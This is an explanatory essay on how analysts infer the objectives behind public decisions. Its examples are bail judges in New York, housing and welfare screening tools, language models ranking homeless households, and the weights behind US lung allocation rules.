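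In the housing example, a wrong assumption about what the officer believed would distort the estimate of what she valued. If she believed that a severe case was 90 per cent likely to arrive, her decision to wait would imply only that she valued housing it at least 1.11 times as much as housing a moderate one. An analyst who assumed that she knew the true figure of 60 per cent would put the minimum at 1.67, and could not detect the mistake from the decision alone.

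The analyst could ask the decision-maker what she expected, or check the forecasts her office gave her. This makes the inference about her objective much more credible, though it assumes she answers honestly and used those forecasts. For a public agency, written reasons and forecasts from the time of a decision may therefore be more useful than thousands of additional decisions without them.

### When a committee makes the decisions

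Even perfectly rational officials can make a series of decisions that no single objective fits. Suppose three officials on a housing committee are deciding whether to give priority to families, older people or rough sleepers.

| Official | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Families | Older people | Rough sleepers |
| Ben | Older people | Rough sleepers | Families |
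| Carla | Rough sleepers | Families | Older people |

In votes between two groups at a time, each decided by two to one, families beat older people with the votes of Ana and Carla, and older people beat rough sleepers with the votes of Ana and Ben. But rough sleepers beat families with the votes of Ben and Carla.

An objective gives each group a number and puts the group with the higher number first. Matching the votes would require giving families a higher number than older people, older people a higher number than rough sleepers, and rough sleepers a higher number than families, which is impossible. An analyst who assumed the votes contained random errors could still fit an objective to them, but it would rank at least one of the three pairs differently from the votes, and the analyst would be treating a deliberate decision as a mistake.

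The analyst may not notice the problem, because committees rarely vote on every pair. If this committee first compares families with older people and then compares the winner with rough sleepers, the record will match Carla's ranking, with rough sleepers first, families second and older people third. If the committee starts with older people and rough sleepers, the record will match Ana's ranking, and if it starts with rough sleepers and families, it will match Ben's. In each case the analyst would find a consistent objective that two of the three officials reject, and whoever set the order of the votes would have determined that objective.

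Majority votes would produce a consistent order rather than a cycle if, for example, the officials were choosing among a small, medium and large budget and each preferred budgets closer to a favourite. An analyst can also study each official separately if the agency keeps records of each official's decisions, as courts do.

### Could any preferences explain a judge's decisions?

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, studied judges one at a time without estimating their objectives. He asked whether any preferences could explain a judge's decisions to release or detain defendants before trial, assuming that the judge predicted risk accurately. If none could, and Rambachan's assumptions were right, the judge must have been making systematic mistakes.

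New York City asks judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. A judge can err by detaining someone who would have appeared or by releasing someone who does not appear. However she weighs these errors, her best policy is to release defendants whose risk is below some threshold. The threshold is 50 per cent if she considers the errors equally bad, and 20 per cent if she considers an unnecessary detention a quarter as bad as a missed court date.

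Rambachan allowed each judge to set her own threshold and vary it by characteristics such as race and age, but it must be the same for all defendants who share those characteristics. Suppose a judge releases some high-risk defendants in one such group, and 40 per cent of them fail to appear. She also detains some low-risk defendants in the same group, of whom at most 25 per cent would have failed to appear. No threshold explains both decisions, since it would have to be at least 40 per cent and at most 25 per cent.

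The judge might have learned something in the courtroom that the data do not include, which could explain why she treated two people with the same record differently. But it cannot explain the averages in the example if she used the information correctly. Everyone she released would then have been at or below her threshold and everyone she detained at or above it, so the same would be true of each group's average.

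Nobody can observe whether detained defendants would have come to court. Rambachan limited the possibilities by using the fact that New York assigns cases to judges almost at random within each courtroom and shift. Suppose the most lenient judges release 90 per cent of a certain type of defendant, and 18 per cent of all defendants of that type are released and fail to appear. Even if the remaining 10 per cent would all have failed to appear, at most 28 per cent would fail to appear if everyone were released. A stricter judge sees similar defendants and releases 60 per cent of them, and 8 per cent of all those she sees are released and fail to appear. The people she detained who would have failed to appear are then at most 20 per cent of all those she sees, or half of the 40 per cent she detained.

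The data covered arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. After dropping cases that did not suit the test, Rambachan had 569,256 cases heard by 265 judges. He tested the 25 judges with the most cases, who together had heard 243,118. There were so many combinations of characteristics that each had only about four cases, too few to compare directly. He therefore trained a model on defendants whom other judges had released and used it to sort defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. He then compared released defendants in the riskier half with detained defendants in the safer half.

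The table shows how many of the 25 judges made decisions that no preferences of the permitted kind could explain. The last column corrects for the false alarms that come from testing many judges at once.

| What may affect the judge's threshold | Judges who fail the test | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
| Race | 12 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
| Race and age | 12 (48%) | 5 (20%) |
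| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 (56%) | 8 (32%) |

Rambachan concludes that at least 20 per cent of these judges made systematic prediction mistakes. The others may have made mistakes that the test could not detect. He found similar results when he also counted new arrests as failures, and the journal version, Rambachan (2024), reports the same minimum for what it calls misconduct risk.

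Where the data were informative, the judges who failed the test acted as if the safest and riskiest defendants differed less in risk than they did. Their clearest inconsistencies all involved defendants in the two safest or two riskiest bands. When the threshold could vary with race and age, three-quarters of these judges were most clearly inconsistent in decisions about Black defendants.

### What a failed test means

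Like the PROGRESA study, the test relies on an exclusion restriction: it assumes that some characteristics, such as a record of missed court dates, can affect the judge's prediction but not her threshold. Rambachan proved that without such a restriction, preferences can explain any pattern of decisions as long as the judge could have had useful private information. He also proved that the restriction is not enough if detained defendants' failure rates could be anything up to 100 per cent.

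A judge can therefore fail the test because the restriction is wrong. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, give the example of family circumstances that the data do not record. If a certain family situation made defendants more likely to miss court but also made the judge more reluctant to detain them, she might deliberately release risky defendants. The test would count this as bad prediction. Trying several restrictions, as in the table, addresses this problem only for characteristics that the data include.

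Rambachan suggests that researchers can also base the restriction on legal or social norms about what judges may take into account. A failed test would then mean that the judge either predicted badly or gave weight to something the norm excludes, and a supervisor would want to know about both. A restriction based on norms is an openly normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable.

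Passing the test shows little about a judge's values. Suppose the highest failure rate in any group she releases is 20 per cent, and the lowest upper limit on the failure rate in any group she detains is 45 per cent. Her threshold for detention could be anywhere between the two, so she might consider an unnecessary detention anywhere from a quarter to about four-fifths as bad as a missed court date. A public body that wanted to write her objective into software would still have to choose a figure in that range.

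### Do past decisions have authority?

An agency that recovered its officials' objective perfectly would still have to decide whether to follow it. One reason to follow it is that past decisions often have a democratic mandate, which an analyst who invents a better objective lacks. Elected politicians, or officials who answer to them, made those decisions under laws that a legislature passed.

Voters and legislators approve programmes and sometimes rules, but they seldom see the weights that an analyst later infers from them. Mexico's voters never had a chance to consider whether an indigenous household's gains should count for 16 per cent less, and PROGRESA's designers did not choose that figure either. The democratic argument for learning objectives from past decisions is stronger when officials explained their priorities in public and could have lost office over them.

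A second reason to follow past decisions is precedent. Someone who applies for housing this year can reasonably expect the same treatment as a similar person who applied last year, and people plan around that expectation. Following past decisions also makes it harder for officials to favour their friends. But a precedent settles cases like the original one, while an inferred objective, like the ministers' formula for business loans, is also applied to cases on which officials might never have agreed. Courts can explain why a new case is different or overrule a bad decision, and a system that runs on inferred weights needs some way to do the same.

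Officials may also know things that nobody has managed to write down, and Rambachan's results provide some evidence for this. He compared an algorithm with the judges who failed his test, using the lowest level of social welfare consistent with the data. Letting the algorithm decide only the safest and riskiest cases never reduced welfare and improved it by up to 20 per cent. Letting it decide every case gave mixed results. When he assumed that an unnecessary detention was between 0.3 and 0.8 times as bad as a missed court date, the algorithm typically did no better than the judges or did worse. He suggests that the judges may have had useful information about defendants of intermediate risk.

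A judge notices things in the courtroom that help her predict what a defendant will do. This is a reason to keep judges involved, but a weaker reason to copy the weights implied by their decisions. Software that uses a judge's threshold without this information loses most of the benefit of her experience.

The most serious objection is that past decisions may have been unjust. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses the near-random assignment of judges to study why New York's judges released white defendants more often than Black ones. It attributes two-thirds of the gap to disparate impact, meaning that judges released white defendants at a higher rate than Black defendants with the same risk of misconduct. An objective learned from these decisions could treat a Black defendant's freedom as less valuable than a white defendant's.

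An analyst could correct this by setting equal weights for both groups. But the reason for the correction would have to come from outside the record of past decisions, for example equality law. Once the agency accepts that the inferred weights on race can be overridden on legal or moral grounds, it needs to explain why the weights on age, income or family size should be kept.

Conditions also change. In 2019 New York greatly restricted when judges can set bail, and Rambachan and Ludwig leave open whether their findings apply to decisions since then. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a common reason for inferring goals instead of copying decisions, which is that a goal can guide behaviour in circumstances the original decision-maker never faced. If the housing officer really values severe cases three times as much as moderate ones, her successor can use that ratio when the number of applicants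 doubles. But this works only if the analyst has separated her values from her beliefs and habits, which can't be done from behaviour alone.

Finally, an accurate description of what officials valued does not establish what an agency ought to value. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. Their result concerns inferring a person's goals from behaviour. A public agency must then get from the goals its officials had to the goals it should have. Rosenfeld and Xu treat the weights in a social welfare function as value judgements that a planner chooses.

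Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that agencies might imitate a successful decision-maker when they face new dilemmas. But an agency needs a standard for judging results before it can call a decision-maker successful. If it can state that standard, it can use it directly to choose among policies. If it can recognize good decisions but cannot state the standard, it could learn from those decisions alone. For example, it might include housing awards that survived an appeal and exclude those from an office later found to have discriminated. The inferred objective would then depend on which examples the agency chose, and officials should be prepared to defend that choice to the people they turn away.

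## Objectives that come in through training data

An agency that learns from selected past decisions at least has to consider which of them were good. Many agencies skip that step, and their developers simply train a model to predict a column in existing records, then rank people by the prediction. The ranking still serves an objective, even though nobody has written one down or estimated one.

Suppose an employment office has 100 places on a course and ranks job seekers by pᵢ, the predicted probability that person i will still be out of work in a year. Giving the places to the top 100 maximizes the sum of pᵢ over the people served, which is the expected number of places that go to people who will still be out of work in a year. The choice of target variable has therefore set an objective, in which a place is worth 1 if it goes to such a person and 0 otherwise. This objective leaves out how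 hard unemployment would be for each person and how much the course would help them.

Ranking people by predicted risk gives the same order as ranking them by weighted gain, as a welfare-maximizing office would, only if people with a higher predicted risk also gain more. In *Bridging the gap*, a review of machine learning in the public sector, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues argue that developers should aim for better decisions and not just more accurate predictions. This may mean estimating the course's effect on each person.

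### Copying decisions and predicting outcomes

A model can predict what an official would have decided or what will happen to the person afterwards. In the invented figures below, a city has one place in transitional housing, which combines longer-term accommodation with support. The family that doesn't get the place goes to an emergency shelter.

| Family | Chance of becoming homeless again after the shelter | Chance after transitional housing | Reduction |
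|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Second | 35% | 15% | 20 points |

A model that predicts renewed homelessness ranks the first family highest, while a model that estimates treatment effects ranks the second highest. A model that copies caseworkers ranks the family they would have chosen highest.

Caseworkers might not follow the official priorities. American homelessness services have to take vulnerability into account, but *Discretionary Trees* (2023), which used machine learning to study caseworkers' decisions, found that they sometimes favoured less vulnerable households that would gain more from intensive help. A model trained to copy their decisions would continue this practice without anyone having approved it. It would also reproduce their prejudices and mistakes, and the effects of shortages at the time. If a caseworker turned a family away because every flat was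 full that week, the record contains only the refusal, and the model may learn that similar families have low priority.

Predicting an outcome avoids copying officials' preferences directly, but many recorded outcomes still depend on what officials do. An arrest, for example, requires an offence and a police officer who notices it. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe how a model can make this worse. If police send more officers to areas that a model classifies as high risk, they make more arrests there whatever the true crime rate, and those arrests become the next round of training data. An outcome model can also base its predictions about people on the results of those who came before them, as happened with England's 2020 exam grades.

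*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that developers should give a model all the information they have. Suppose two people each have a 20 per cent chance of committing an offence, but police detect half of all offences in the first person's neighbourhood and a quarter in the second's. Their chances of arrest are then 10 and 5 per cent. A model that uses their neighbourhoods predicts arrests more accurately, but it rates the first person as twice as risky as the second, even though they are equally likely to offend.

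Obermeyer and co-authors reported in 2019 that an algorithm widely used in American health care chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs.

Some decisions also require a normative judgement that factual labels don't contain. *Judging facts, judging norms* points out that courts use predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend to make normative judgements about bail and sentencing. As with the judges' thresholds described earlier, someone still has to decide how high the risk must be to justify jail.

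### Bail decisions in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison of a predictive model with officials. The paper uses the New York arrest records that Rambachan later used in his test of judges. Of about 1.46 million cases, 758,027 involved a decision about release before trial. Its model predicted who would miss a court date from defendants' age, charges and criminal records.

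In a study by Kleinberg and colleagues, judges released nearly half of the defendants whom a model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released missed court. The researchers also simulated a policy in which the model's predictions determined who was detained. This policy could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent without detaining more people, or reduce detention by up to 41.9 per cent without more failures to appear.

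These results are hard to verify because the records again lack outcomes for detained defendants. The researchers could count the failures the model would prevent by detaining people judges had released, but not those it would cause by releasing people judges had detained.

The researchers partly avoided this problem by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and stricter judges release 80, of whom 12 miss court. The model can then choose ten of the lenient judges' 90 to detain. The other 80 were actually released, so the researchers know how many of them missed court. If only nine did, the model did better than the stricter judges at the same release rate. The simulation that produced the largest gains also assumed that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. If judges detained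 people because of warning signs that the records do not show, the real gains would be smaller.

A second problem is omitted-payoff bias. It arises when researchers compare an algorithm with people on the predicted outcome alone, although the people were also pursuing other goals. For example, a judge might release a mother so that she can look after her children, despite a high risk that she will miss court. If the comparison counts only missed court dates, her release looks like a mistake.

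Kleinberg and colleagues checked for some of the other goals judges might have. In their simulations, using the model could also reduce every category of crime they measured, including violent crime, and it could produce gains while reducing racial disparities in detention. These results make it less likely that judges were accepting more missed court dates in exchange for greater safety or racial equality, but the checks cannot cover goals that the data don't record, such as keeping a family together. Rambachan's later test supports the same conclusion, since it found systematic mistakes even after allowing for a range of preferences.

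For an agency deciding whether to use such a model, omitted payoffs are a policy problem as well as a measurement problem. If the model made the decisions, they would no longer reflect concern for the mother's children, even though no one had chosen to drop that concern.

### New York's release assessment

New York judges still make pretrial release decisions, but they now have a new tool to inform them. *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Peterson, 2020) describes a score introduced in November 2019 to replace one in use since 2003. It was introduced by the New York City Criminal Justice Agency, a nonprofit that interviews people before their first court hearing. The agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026) gives the tool's objective as estimating how likely a person is to return to court, using eight factors chosen from an analysis of 1.6 million cases. According to the agency's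 *Release Assessment* page, the factors, scoring and formulas are public, and people can challenge and correct their own assessments. The tool's target variable closely matches a purpose written into state law, so the tool comes close to having a stated objective.

Judges often disagree with the tool's recommendations. In *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) examined 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The table shows how often the tool recommended release without bail or supervision, and how often judges then granted it.

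| Charge | Tool recommended release | Judges followed that recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% |

Goh and colleagues conclude that judges give too much weight to criminal history and unstable housing, because the score already includes both. They also note that a violent felony charge does not make someone less likely to attend court. Of the people released in line with the tool's recommendation, 90 per cent attended every court date.

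This criticism assumes that judges should care only about court attendance. State law partly supports that assumption, since it does not let judges set bail because someone seems dangerous. But it also lists many factors that judges must consider, and since 2022 these have included whether the alleged offence involved serious harm. A judge who sets bail because of such harm may be mispredicting attendance, following the list, or pursuing public safety despite the law. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether judges considered the recommendations at all.

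A model trained on these judges' decisions could also reproduce a racial gap in release rates, which a model trained on court attendance would not have to do. The tool recommended release for 87 per cent of Black people and 85 per cent of white people. In violent felony cases where it recommended release, judges released 26 per cent of Black defendants and 43 per cent of white defendants. Controlling for other recorded factors reduced that gap from 17 percentage points to nine.

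### Child protection in Allegheny County

Levy and colleagues noted that Allegheny County's screening tool predicts an outcome that officials help to produce. The tool gives call workers a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report of suspected abuse or neglect. *AI Mismatches* (2025) describes the tool's target as the chance that a child will enter foster care within two years. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool in another county, treats removal from home as implying a high risk of maltreatment.

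Removal from home can be a poor measure of abuse. If nobody discovers that a child is being abused, the child stays at home and enters the training data as a low-risk case. Poor families enter it as high-risk cases if an agency is quick to remove their children. Even at predicting removal, the tool is only moderately accurate. *Better Together?* cites a 2019 figure of 0.72 for Allegheny, meaning that if you picked one child who was later removed and one who was not, the removed child would have the higher score 72 per cent of the time.

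*The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 study by Gerchick and co-authors, examined the values in the tool's design and questioned its choice of data, among other things. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the tool draws on a county system that links 21 sources, including records of county jail bookings and of publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. Critics argue that a record in these programmes is often a sign of poverty. A family that pays for private therapy leaves no such record, so the tool can direct more scrutiny at poor families with the same problems. The tool's creators defend using the data by saying they improve accuracy. Gerchick and co-authors reply that putting accuracy first is itself a value judgement that others could reasonably reject. The county's use of information about disability has reportedly also drawn legal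 scrutiny.

They also objected that some records never expire. A parent who spent time in jail years ago cannot remove that fact from the score by living differently.

Another choice was how to combine the children's scores into one label for the household. The tool emphasizes the highest score. Suppose one child in ten scores in the top band and siblings' scores are unrelated. A home with one child then has a 10 per cent chance of the highest label, but a home with four children has a 34 per cent chance, although no child in it is at greater risk. Siblings' scores are probably similar, which makes the difference smaller. A county that used the average score would treat large families more leniently but might overlook one child in serious danger.

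Gerchick and co-authors recalculated the labels under alternative designs and found that grouping the scores differently changed which households counted as high risk and how large the racial disparities were. The policy can therefore change while the underlying predictions stay the same. Someone at the county or its supplier had to choose a grouping method, a seemingly technical decision that affected which families would face an investigation.

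Call workers can soften the effect. County guidelines strongly encourage them to investigate the highest-scoring cases, but they do not have to follow every score, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research by Cheng, Stapleton and others, who found that decisions based on the tool alone would have been racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding the tool. The same review describes call workers who had been told so little about how the tool worked that they made a game of guessing its scores.

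How the county uses a prediction matters as much as the prediction itself. Allegheny also has a model called Hello Baby, which sorts families into three tiers of early support. A mistaken high score in Hello Baby may lead to an unnecessary offer of help, while one in the screening tool may lead to an unnecessary investigation.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to deal with these problems before it put a model into use. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported on the effort in a joint investigation in 2025. The city wanted software, called Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that should be investigated for possible fraud or error. Caseworkers already did this, and officials hoped a model would be fairer and lead to fewer unnecessary investigations.

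The developers trained the model on the results of past investigations, so the data included no findings about applications that investigators had not examined. If caseworkers had been more suspicious of one group, the files would contain more of that group's mistakes, whether or not its members made more of them. The target also made little distinction between an honest error on a form and deliberate fraud, since either could justify an investigation.

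Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The first version still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, because the characteristics that remain can stand in for the ones developers remove.

The city then had to define fairness. It focused on wrongful flags and wanted unnecessary investigations to fall evenly across groups. This was a value judgment, and the city could have chosen another definition. Suppose 10 per cent of applications in one group and 20 per cent in another contain serious errors. If the city flags the same share of each group, it will investigate more people in the first group who have done nothing wrong, even if it finds every error. If it equalizes wrongful flags, it will probably flag more people in the second group overall. A city usually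 cannot satisfy both definitions, so it has to explain its choice to the group that the other definition would have favoured.

The developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others, and the bias in their tests largely disappeared. In 2023 the city tried the model, Smart Check, on real applications. The bias returned in a different direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the ones that needed investigation. The city stopped the project.

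The pilot shows why a fairness result from old records may not last, since next year's applicants can differ from the people officials investigated in the past. It also shows why goals should be stated in advance. Amsterdam had set out to reduce investigations and treat groups equally, so officials had a clear reason to stop when the model did neither. Clients' representatives on the city's welfare advisory council had a more basic objection, which no change to the training data could have answered. They did not think the city should use an algorithm to look for suspects among people asking for help.

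### Language models in casework

A public agency can find out which column of data the developers trained a bail or welfare model to predict. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, has no target variable for need or merit. Its developer trains it to predict text and then to give answers that people approve of. If a caseworker asks it which of two families should get a flat, its answer depends on that training and on the wording of the question.

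In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave eight language models, including versions of GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, ten pairs of homeless households and asked which household in each pair should get transitional housing. They told the models that this housing was scarce but not whether to favour the needier household or the one more likely to do well, so the models had to supply that part of the objective.

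When the models were given only predictions of whether each household would become homeless again, almost all consistently chose the household with the lower risk. The exception was GPT-3.5, which chose the higher-risk household 94 per cent of the time. An agency that replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, from the same company, could therefore have reversed its priorities without changing its instructions. When the models were given household details but no predictions, they chose the household in greater need in some pairs and the one more likely to succeed in others. Members of the public had shown a similar pattern in an earlier study with the same ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few to describe a model's values in general, but they show that the choice of model can matter.

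Pokharel and colleagues then used real assessments from St. Louis to produce complete rankings. To keep the data confidential, they ran two small models on their own computers, one from Meta's Llama family and one from DeepSeek. Each model compared about 40 per cent of possible pairs, and an algorithm combined the answers into a ranking. The researchers then repeated the process to see if the order would change. In the table, 1 means an identical order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. The official score is the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that many American communities have used to measure vulnerability.

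| Group | Households | Llama, first run and second run | DeepSeek, first run and second run | Llama and official score | DeepSeek and official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18 | 0.12 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.22 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15 | 0.06 |

The last two columns use each model's first run. A family near the top of the list in one run could easily be near the bottom in the next. The researchers found little overlap between runs in the answers that explained the rankings, and a question left blank sometimes had a strong influence.

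The low agreement with the official score is harder to interpret. Pokharel and colleagues treat it as a failure to recognize vulnerability, but in their prompt they asked whom to prioritize for housing, not who was most vulnerable. A model that favoured households likely to do well would tend to disagree with a vulnerability score, which might partly explain Llama's negative figures. Critics also say the official score is biased against some groups and oversimplifies people's needs.

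The rankings can also be compared with caseworkers' decisions. Among single adults, the official score ranked someone who later received intensive housing help above someone who did not 69 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for Llama and about 52 per cent for DeepSeek. For families and young people, every ranking was close to chance. Housing often depends on what is available that week, so no ranking could have predicted these decisions very well.

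The same team followed this up with Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, which separates two ways in which a ranking can be unreliable. A model may contradict itself within a run by preferring household A to B, B to C, and C to A, like the housing committee whose votes went in a circle. The coefficient of consistency measures how often this happens:

ζ = 1 − T / Tₘₐₓ

Here T is the number of circular triples, and Tₘₐₓ is the largest number possible. Thirty households form 4,060 triples, of which at most 1,120 can be circular. A model that produced 112 circular triples would score 0.9, and one that ordered each pair at random would score about 0.09 on average.

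A model may also give a different ranking each time it runs. This fault is separate from self-contradiction. A program that shuffled the households at random and answered every comparison from the shuffled list would never contradict itself within a run, but its rankings would be worthless. The researchers tested small Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models on the St. Louis data and on emergency department records. Llama contradicted itself least in all four datasets. Qwen gave the most stable rankings in all four but contradicted itself most in three, so an agency that checked only one kind of consistency could pick the wrong model.

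The distinction also suggests different remedies. In the experiments, rankings became more stable as the number of comparisons grew, but the rate of circular triples hardly changed. An agency whose model rarely contradicts itself but gives unstable rankings can therefore run more comparisons. If the model often contradicts itself, a household's place on the list depends partly on how the software happens to resolve the contradictions. Comparing all 435 pairs in a sample of 30 households is enough to estimate how common contradictions are.

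These ranking results come from models with seven or eight billion parameters, which were small even when the researchers tested them. Larger and newer models may be much more consistent. Their priorities would then be more predictable but could still be wrong, and Pokharel and colleagues note that their measures cannot detect bias that is perfectly consistent. To find out whether a model's priorities are right, an agency would have to state whom it wants to put first, include this in the instructions, and check the resulting list against it. It would have to repeat the check whenever the vendor changed the model.

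## US lung allocation: weights inferred from old rules, then stated and revised

When someone in the United States dies and their lungs can be transplanted, a computer ranks the patients on the national waiting list, and hospitals receive offers in that order. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which works under federal oversight, writes the ranking rules. Until 2023, these rules sorted patients into classes and had no formula for weighing one consideration against another. To replace them, the OPTN paid researchers to work out which weights the old rules implied, and asked patients and professionals what the weights should be. It then adopted a published score, which it has since revised.

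### Thirty-six classes in a fixed order

Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) describe the rules that applied in 2018 in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*. The computer drew six zones around each donor's hospital. The nearest reached 250 nautical miles (about 460 kilometres), the next 500, and the last covered everyone beyond 2,500. Every patient in a nearer zone came before every patient in a farther one.

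Within each zone, the rules for lungs from adult donors put patients aged 12 or over before younger children, and patients with the donor's blood type before those with a different but compatible type. This produced 36 classes in a fixed order. For patients aged 12 or over, medical need affected priority only within a class, through a lung allocation score from 0 to 100. The score compared how long a patient would probably live in the next year with and without a transplant, and gave survival without one twice the weight.

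Medical need could not make up for being even one mile outside the nearest zone. A very sick patient with a score of 90 whose hospital was 251 miles from the donor therefore came after a patient with a score of 30 inside that zone.

### Fitting a score to the rules

Stewart and colleagues used rank-ordered logit, the kind of model that Björkegren and colleagues later applied to PROGRESA. It looks for the score that makes the observed order most likely. The data were 6,466 match runs from 2018, each of which is the list of patients that the computer produced for an adult donor's lungs. An average run ranked 402 patients, which gave about 2.6 million entries in all. The fitted score was

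score = 0.040 × medical score − 0.007 × distance − 1.601 × child + 1.008 × blood type

Distance is in nautical miles, and child is 1 for patients under 12 and 0 for others. Blood type is 1 if the patient's type is identical to the donor's and −1 if it is not. Dividing one coefficient by another gives the exchange rate between two factors. An extra 25 points of medical score are worth 1 point, the same as being 143 miles closer. An identical blood type is worth as much as being 288 miles closer.

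The negative figure for children does not reflect a general view of how much children matter, because being under 12 added 1.946 points in a separate model for lungs from donors under 18. The model also has no treatment effects, so its coefficients measure priority in the ranking and cannot be read as welfare weights.

Stewart and colleagues checked the fit with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if every pair of patients is in the same order in both rankings and −1 if every pair is in the opposite order. The average over 2,359 match runs was 0.803, so the fitted score and the rules put about 90 per cent of pairs in the same order. At that rate, a list of 402 patients would have about 8,000 pairs in the opposite order. Tau gives pairs at the bottom of the list the same weight as pairs at the top, although the patients at the top get the first offers.

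The fitted formula differs from some of the computer's decisions because it adds up considerations that the old rules applied in strict order. The differences don't reflect mistakes like those a judge might make, because the computer followed the rules exactly.

### Trade-offs the rules never made

Stewart and colleagues give an example with two adults who have the donor's blood type.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
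|---|---|---|
| Medical score | 50 | 90 |
| Distance | 200 miles | 251 miles |
| Points for medical need | 2.000 | 3.600 |
| Points for distance | −1.400 | −1.757 |
| Points for blood type | 1.008 | 1.008 |
| Fitted score | 1.608 | 2.851 |
| Place under the actual rules | First | Second |

The fitted score ranks B first, and would continue to until B was about 428 miles away. The rules rank A first because B is just outside the nearest zone. If B's hospital were two miles closer, the rules would also rank B first, although B's fitted score would rise by only 0.014.

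The old rules ignored distance within a zone and gave it absolute priority between zones. Stewart and colleagues describe their coefficient as an average of these two treatments. Their formula equates 25 points of medical need with 143 miles because they assumed that each extra mile counts equally. Nobody at the network had chosen that ratio, and the old rules never applied it.

They acknowledge that the fitted values may differ from what policymakers intended, and see the score mainly as a baseline to compare with the values people wanted. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, a report to the network's lung committee, also lists the fitted score as a possible backup policy if the transplant community could not agree on a new one. Adopting it would have moved patients such as B ahead of patients such as A, even though it would have appeared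 to continue the old rules.

Stewart and colleagues also ranked the four factors by importance, measured as the largest difference each could make to the score. Distances in the data went up to 4,415 miles, so distance could change the score by up to 30.9 points, compared with 3.8 for medical need. Alcorn's report converts these differences into percentages and gives distance 81 per cent.

The percentage depends heavily on the most distant patient. The table repeats the calculation with shorter maximum distances and the same coefficients.

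| Distance of the farthest patient | Proximity | Medical score | Blood type | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,415 miles | 81% | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| 1,000 miles | 48% | 27% | 14% | 11% |
| 500 miles | 32% | 35% | 18% | 15% |

Medical need becomes the most important factor once the farthest patient is less than about 550 miles away. Alcorn notes that transplanting lungs over 4,415 miles might not be feasible, and that less extreme distances gave proximity far less than 81 per cent, though still the largest share. An official who saw only the 81 per cent figure could easily have concluded that little except geography mattered under the old rules.

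### Turning comparisons into weights

The lung committee wanted the new score to help short patients, who can accept fewer lungs, and patients whose antibodies rule out many donors. The old rules had used neither consideration, so they provided no basis for weighting them. In 2020 the network therefore asked people directly, using a method for eliciting weights called the Analytic Hierarchy Process. Participants compare attributes two at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

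Suppose a participant rates medical urgency as twice as important as survival after the transplant and six times as important as efficient placement. She also rates survival as three times as important as efficient placement. Her ratings are consistent, and they give weights of 60 per cent for urgency, 30 per cent for survival and 10 per cent for efficient placement.

If her last answer were five instead of three, her answers would conflict, because two times five is ten and she had said six. With three attributes, the analyst can find compromise weights by multiplying each attribute's three ratings together (including 1 for the attribute against itself), taking the cube root, and scaling the results to add up to 100. The weights become about 58, 34 and 8 per cent. This treats a rating of 9 as nine times as important, which may not be what someone means by "extremely".

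The network received 196 responses. Transplant hospital staff made up 44 per cent of participants and patients 31 per cent. The six attributes made 15 pairs to compare, and participants spent an average of eight minutes on the exercise, or about half a minute per pair. Alcorn reminded the committee that this was not a public opinion survey.

Committee members also completed the exercise. The table compares the answers with the weights inferred from the old rules and the weights the network adopted in March 2023. All figures are percentages.

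| Attribute | Inferred from old rules | Committee, 2020 | Community, 2020 | Adopted, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival without a transplant) | 7 | 27 | 18 | 25 |
| Survival after a transplant | 3 | 10 | 19 | 25 |
| Age | 4 | 26 | 22 | 20 |
| Biology (blood type, antibodies, height) | 5 | 19 | 18 | 15 |
| Having donated an organ in the past | – | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Proximity or placement efficiency | 81 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

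Alcorn's table lists the committee's figure for biology as 10 per cent, but the column adds up to only 91 per cent. His report gives the committee's total for attributes that promote equity as 54 per cent, which implies 19 per cent for biology.

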